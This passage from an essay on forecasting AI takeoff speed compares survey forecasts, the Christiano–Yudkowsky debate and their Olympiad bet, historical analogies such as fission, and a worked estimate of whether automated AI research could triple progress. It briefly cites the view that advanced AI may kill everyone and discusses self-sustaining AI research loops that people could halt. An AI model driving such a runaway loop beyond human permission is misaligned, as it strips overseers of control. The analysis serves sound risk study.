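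The wording of a survey question can change a forecast more than a year of news does. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the forecast date was 2047 for machines that do every *task* better than people, but 2116 for full automation of every *occupation*, according to the AI Futures Project. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. The answers also changed considerably depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year at which it reached a given probability. Readers can compare two surveys only if both asked the same question in the same form.

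Forecasts from the 2022 tournament show a similar effect. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence existed. Among superforecasters who also completed a later questionnaire, the median forecast was a 21 per cent chance by 2050. The questionnaire defined such intelligence as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the economy as much. The superforecasters gave that only a 13 per cent chance, even by 2070. The stricter definition probably explains much of the difference, but it could also come partly from who answered, since only about 30 of the 78 who completed the questionnaire had answered the Bostrom question.

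A percentage in a survey may not be a probability. The institute's panel predicted what share of its members would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but the institute first presented the results as the chances of the three scenarios. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* explains why this was wrong. A forecaster who is certain that 30 per cent of a jury will vote to convict thinks the chance of a majority voting to convict is zero, not 30 per cent.

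A commenter on titotal's post argues that the slow scenario was also too ambitious, since it included household robots that some optimistic forecasters did not expect until the 2030s. Respondents who expected less progress than this still had to treat it as the slow case. The Forecasting Research Institute states in a notice on *Introducing LEAP* that it has corrected its description of the results.

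### Why an arrival date is not the probability of a jump

Published dates often depend on assumptions that headlines leave out. The panel's median expert gave artificial general intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2050, assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists. The median expert put the chance of that agreement at 80 per cent. Someone who gave both answers would therefore put the overall chance of general AI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and would not reach an even chance until about 2057.

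The AI Futures Project gives dates that assume companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing them down. Until August 2026, only some of its forecasters made this assumption. Comparing the project's dates with a forecast that allows for regulation would exaggerate the disagreement about AI itself.

The date by which a forecaster expects AI to reach some capability doesn't show whether she expects a sudden jump. Two forecasters could both expect an AI system to match the best human experts by 2035, one through steady improvement every year and the other through eight slow years followed by a jump. If new evidence moves both dates to 2032, neither has necessarily changed her probability of a jump.

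Subtracting one median date from another can make a forecaster seem to expect a slower final rise in AI capability than they do. Greenblatt's median date for AI that surpasses top human experts is about 3.5 years after his median date for the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human AI researchers than its modern AI. But if the earlier milestone comes before 2035, his median for the time between the two is only about 1.75 years. Each milestone has some chance of taking decades, and these long delays push the later median date back much more than they lengthen a typical gap. He also expects a faster rise if the first milestone comes early.

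Forecasters can avoid this confusion by giving a separate probability for a fast rise, as Lifland did in December 2025. He estimated that if AI fully automated coding, superintelligence, which he defines as AI much better than the best people at nearly all mental work, would have a 30 per cent chance of following within a year and a 60 per cent chance within three. In the central case of the group's model, better research judgment alone does not create a self-sustaining loop, because each doubling of AI's effect on research takes 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of the simulations, however, the doublings become faster.

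To forecast a rapid rise that begins by a given date, one must multiply two probabilities. Lifland's colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance in August 2026 that AI would automate coding by January 2030. Someone who accepted that figure and Lifland's 30 per cent would calculate:

- 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, or 18 per cent

This estimate combines the chance that AI automates coding by January 2030 with the chance that superintelligence follows within a year. The group's correction for training time would lower the second figure. But its model also links early automation with a faster rise in capability, which would raise that figure if automation comes by 2030. A survey that asked the same people for both figures each year could show whether new demonstrations were changing when they expected automation, how fast they expected capability to rise afterwards, or both.

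## Applying the past cases to AI

People who expect a sudden jump in AI and people who expect steady progress both argue from the history of technology, often from the same events. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, and the economist Robin Hanson began one long dispute in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took over the case for gradual progress from Hanson.

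### What expert doubt is worth

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky uses this story, along with Fermi's ten per cent, in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that someone who can't yet see how to do a thing feels the same doubt whether it is two years away or decades away. People also said "fifty years" when flight really was decades off, so he doesn't claim that such a forecast means a breakthrough is near.

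If AI researchers doubt that a jump will happen because they can't see how it would, their doubt has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should not change a forecaster's probability of a jump.

Yudkowsky adds that the best-informed people determine when a breakthrough comes, and that everyone else knows less. Three months before the Chicago reactor ran, Fermi no longer doubted that it would work, but a physicist outside the project might still have thought a reactor was fifty years away. Most people who forecast AI are in that physicist's position.

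He also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers for the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that no program would get 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns a reader can interpret only with common sense. The best score then was between 50 and 60 per cent, and within months a program reached about 70. Anyone who says a jump is far off can take the same test by listing what they are confident AI will not do in the next two years.

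The essay's weakness is its choice of cases. Wright and Fermi were too doubtful, but many physicists in 1987 were too hopeful about room-temperature superconductors, as were the people who bet on LK-99. Fermi is also an awkward example, because his case suggests that a doubtful expert can revise in time. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, says Fermi remained a sceptic almost until the reactor ran, but credits him with changing course before the technology existed. He had set out to test the idea within days of hearing about fission.

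### The case for weaker versions first

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated passage by passage, argues that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one and would change the world almost as much. If a company can raise a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much on a weaker one and made enormous profits. Abrupt gains should therefore be rare wherever many people are spending heavily on improvement.

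In a discussion of the Wright brothers with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano argues that the first aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and that flying turned into an industry along the way. Few people were working on flight in 1903 because the first aeroplane would not matter yet, so a small team could get ahead.

Grace's cases give his argument some support, because even large jumps often began with a poor product. The first transatlantic telegraph was a huge jump for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words. A ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

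However, Grace ended the project thinking jumps were more common than she had believed at the start. She also found them about half as often in trends that stayed linear or exponential as in trends that switched between the two. The trend in AI capability changed slope in 2024 and has been fairly steady since, so it doesn't clearly belong to either group.

### The 2021 debate

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions come first but denies that they have a proportionate effect. He says a nearly critical reactor did exist an hour before the critical one. The Wrights built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80 per cent slower. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas handled a tenth of its transactions. His favourite example is the chimpanzee, which has most of a human's brain structure but far less than a tenth of our impact on the world.

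Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful machines. Useful abilities should therefore appear in crude form as early as developers can produce them. Yudkowsky thinks this explanation misses the point, because a small evolutionary change in design still produced a huge gain in general ability, and AI developers could find such a change too.

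Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answers that a tiny improvement in a nuclear reactor can make an enormous difference to its output. The reactor's neutron factor, *k*, is the number of new splits that each split causes. If a thousand neutrons go through 10,000 rounds at a *k* of 0.999, none are left, but at 1.001 there are about 22 million.

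The arithmetic is right, but how sudden the growth is also depends on how long each round takes. In a reactor, a round takes a fraction of a second, so 10,000 rounds fit into less than an hour. If each generation of AI took three months and produced 1.001 times as much improvement as the last, the improvement per generation would grow by 0.4 per cent in a year. AI could take off quickly only if the factor rose well above 1 or the generations became much shorter.

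Fermi's team was also not surprised when the reactor started, because they had measured *k* in dozens of smaller stacks and watched it approach 1. The reactor's output jumped, but *k*, which controlled it, rose gradually. For a forecaster, whether anyone can measure the corresponding quantity for AI matters more than whether the output would jump.

Christiano proposed a milestone that comes close to such a measurement. At some point, he said, AI will make people and AI together twice as good at AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, not thousands of times faster. He argues that if a system could explode in capability within a day, then years earlier there would have been one that could do so within a month, and the explosion would have started with that one.

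METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve at 1.9 times the earlier rate is close to his milestone, but it covers only one company and well-specified tasks. It is mild evidence for Christiano, who predicted a period in which AI measurably speeds up research before anything more dramatic happens. Yudkowsky's view allowed for such a period but didn't require it. It would be easier to tell which account is right if the rate doubled again within a year, as Christiano's example suggests, or if one system suddenly did far more.

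Christiano also named conditions under which he would move towards Yudkowsky's view. One is a jump in research spending, from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. He gives a similar explanation for AlphaGo, the program that beat the best Go players. He thinks it gained a few years because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He also thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people won't or can't use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day change their minds.

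Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano expected the revenue of coding assistants to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two. A forecaster who wouldn't be surprised by either outcome can't gain or lose credit when one of them happens, and Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted strange events at the end but none beforehand.

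### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually disagreed about something they could check. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, and a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16 per cent or more.

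Christiano also wrote down how he would revise his forecasts. A gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 per cent. He did not say how far these probabilities would fall without a gold medal, but revisions, weighted by their probability, must average to zero. His 30 per cent should therefore have fallen to about 28, and his 25 to about 24. His numbers imply that he thought a gold medal was 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it was not.

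In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced models that had each solved the same five of the six Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. The bet's deadline was somewhat unclear because Christiano and Yudkowsky had both at one point spoken of the end of 2025, according to a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. A reader's comment below *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reports that the market resolved to Yes and that Christiano confirmed the result.

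Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had trusted them equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much on such questions. Christiano at first suggested this weighting, then said it would also be reasonable to adjust very little, since neither of them had thought about the question for long. He believed most people in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 per cent, so the result supports the common view in the field as much as Yudkowsky's.

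The bet did not settle whether AI progress jumps. Christiano warned beforehand that it would be weak evidence on this question, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate and little money had gone into proving theorems by machine. A weaker system had also come before the ones that won medals. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* notes that Google's AlphaProof solved four of the six problems in 2024. After the medals, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) judged that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

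It is not clear how far the result moved Christiano. The March 2026 remark on fast takeoff that Wiblin quotes gives a different reason.

### Comparing AI with the past cases, feature by feature

| | Fission | Ice cliffs | Claimed superconductors | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone calculate the threshold? | Yes, after measuring neutron losses | The height of a cliff that falls, but not the speed of retreat | No | On paper, but the inputs are very uncertain |
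| Decisive measurement | *k* above 1 | A long retreat by repeated collapse | Zero resistance and an expelled magnetic field | None that everyone accepts |
| Outside checks | Separate teams in New York and Paris | Other teams' models | Many laboratories within weeks | METR, using a company's own data |
| Experts' stake in the answer | Patents and research funding for some | Scientific reputation | Large for the discoverers, small for most others | Many of the best-informed work for developers |
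| What keeps it going | Nothing more, once somebody has built it | Nothing more, once the ice starts to collapse | Does not apply | Chips, money and permission in every round |

The most important difference from fission, shown in the first row, is that nobody can measure what an AI system adds to research as directly as physicists could count neutrons. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining loop corresponds to *k* and also has a threshold at 1. With the inputs given earlier, the product ranges from 0.3 to 1.2, depending on how productive AI makes engineers and how fast algorithms improve. Physicists knew as little about *k* in early 1939, but they narrowed the range by counting neutrons.

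Without a decisive measurement, a forecaster has to combine benchmark scores, staff surveys, code counts and time horizons. Training a model to write better code improves all four, so four favourable results may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

METR's study is better evidence than a company's announcement, but it isn't a replication like the Tokyo group's copper-oxide work, because METR relied on Anthropic's data, whereas the Tokyo group made its own sample. The case would be much stronger if a second company let outsiders measure its models in the same way and they found a similar speed-up.

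Past experts had interests at stake too. Szilard, for example, held a patent. With AI, nobody can be sure which way experts' interests bias their estimates. METR found that Anthropic's August report erred on the low side. A forecaster who doesn't know the direction of a bias can't correct for it by moving her estimate up or down, so she should widen her range instead.

Unlike the collapse of an ice sheet, automated AI research needs people to supply new chips, electricity and training runs, and managers or governments can stop it at any round. This gives people many chances to prevent a jump, but it also makes the forecast depend on human decisions, which technical experts can predict badly, as Bohr did with the atomic bomb.

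### The closest match for each AI mechanism

| AI mechanism | Closest past case | What they share | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assisting researchers | The heart-drug trial | An easily counted effect (lines of code, extra heartbeats) stands in for the outcome people want | Anthropic's models did improve faster, whereas the patients died more often |
| AI research that sustains itself | Ice-cliff collapse | Each step could set off the next, and counteracting forces may stop it | Developers can work to remove the obstacles; nobody is trying to make the ice collapse |
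| Reasoning models | Copper-oxide superconductors | A real effect that others soon reproduced, followed by faster progress | The superconductor was 140 years ahead of its trend; reasoning models began with a small step |
| Thresholds in training | The first non-stop transatlantic flight | Steady progress on one quantity appears as a leap on another | Everyone knew the width of the Atlantic; nobody knows most thresholds in advance |

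Fission in 1940 is nearly as good a match for the self-sustaining loop as the ice cliffs are. Physicists then had a mechanism with many possible arrangements, only one of which had to work, and AI developers can likewise try many ways around a shortage of chips or ideas. Closer study of the ice cliffs mostly revealed forces that slow their collapse, while closer study of fission mostly revealed ways to reduce neutron losses. A forecaster who considers only one of these cases will be too confident about whether further research on AI will make a sudden jump seem more or less likely.

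### A worked forecast

In their pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. The question here uses a public score and a later deadline: will the leading score on Epoch AI's index rise by at least 42 points in some twelve-month period ending by 31 December 2029? Such a rise would be three times the recent trend of 14 points a year and would put AI two years ahead of it.

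What counts as a threefold acceleration depends heavily on the baseline. Models before reasoning gained 6 points a year on the index, so tripling that rate would require only 18 points a year, and the index has lately been rising by about 16.

The probabilities below are illustrative. Each of the first five assumes that the conditions above it have been met. The last two columns show the whole forecast when that row's input moves to each end of its range and the others stay at their middle values.

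| Condition | Range | Middle | Forecast at low end | Forecast at high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability: by the end of 2028, AI does month-long research projects as well as a company's staff | 35–75% | 55% | 10% | 18% |
| Strength: this work is enough to triple the rate of progress | 20–70% | 45% | 8% | 20% |
| Chips: there are enough for the experiments and training | 60–90% | 75% | 12% | 16% |
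| Permission: neither companies nor governments halt it | 65–90% | 80% | 12% | 15% |
| Time: twelve months at that pace fit in before the deadline | 50–85% | 70% | 11% | 16% |
| Another route, if any of these fails | 2–8% | 4% | 12% | 18% |

With the middle values, the forecast is:

- 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.104 for the main route
- 0.104 + 0.896 × 0.04 = 0.140, or 14 per cent in all

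Setting every input to its low end gives 3 per cent, and setting every input to its high end gives 41.

The range for ability starts above Greenblatt's 26 per cent for full automation of AI research by the same date, because month-long projects are an easier target. Its upper end is well below certainty because AI agents failed at the two research papers described earlier. For strength, the present speed-up of 1.9 times would have to reach 3 and appear in released models. The other routes include a new training method and AI assistance that falls short of whole projects. Reasoning models multiplied the rate by about 2.3, so another change of that size would not be enough.

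Varying strength across its range changes the answer most, from 8 to 20 per cent. The inputs are multiplied together, so the effect of each depends on the ratio between the high and low ends of its range. That ratio is 3.5 for strength and about 2 for ability. People who argue mainly about when AI will be able to do research are therefore focusing on the second most important input.

The middle figure lies between the pilot's medians of 8 per cent for superforecasters and 20 per cent for experts. This doesn't confirm any of these figures, because the questions and deadlines differ.

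The forecast also shouldn't be read as support for either side of the 2021 debate. Christiano expects AI to pass through a stage of threefold acceleration. Yudkowsky told him that he mainly expected ordinary economic growth until the moment everybody dies, so he could, without contradicting himself, give such an acceleration a lower probability than Christiano does and still be far more worried.

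If AI clearly succeeds at the month-long projects, its ability becomes certain and the forecast rises from 14 to 22 per cent. It goes no higher because the result doesn't show that the extra research would triple the rate of progress. If instead somebody proved that it would, the forecast would rise to 26 per cent, and if somebody proved that it would not, the forecast would fall to 4 per cent.

A test of strength could work like Fermi's smaller stacks. An outside group would give comparable research teams the same number of chips, some with the newest AI and some with a model one year older, and compare how much each team improved a new system. Suppose the teams with the newest AI have a 70 per cent chance of achieving twice as much if AI research is strong enough for a threefold acceleration, and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. If they do achieve twice as much, the probability that AI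 research is that strong rises from 45 to 74 per cent, and the forecast rises to 20 per cent. If they do not, the two figures fall to 23 and 9 per cent.

Forecasters will learn the answer even if nobody runs such a test, because the twelve months have to begin by the end of 2028. If the index is still rising by 15 points a year in the spring of 2029, the forecast probability should be close to zero, however well AI does research in the laboratory.
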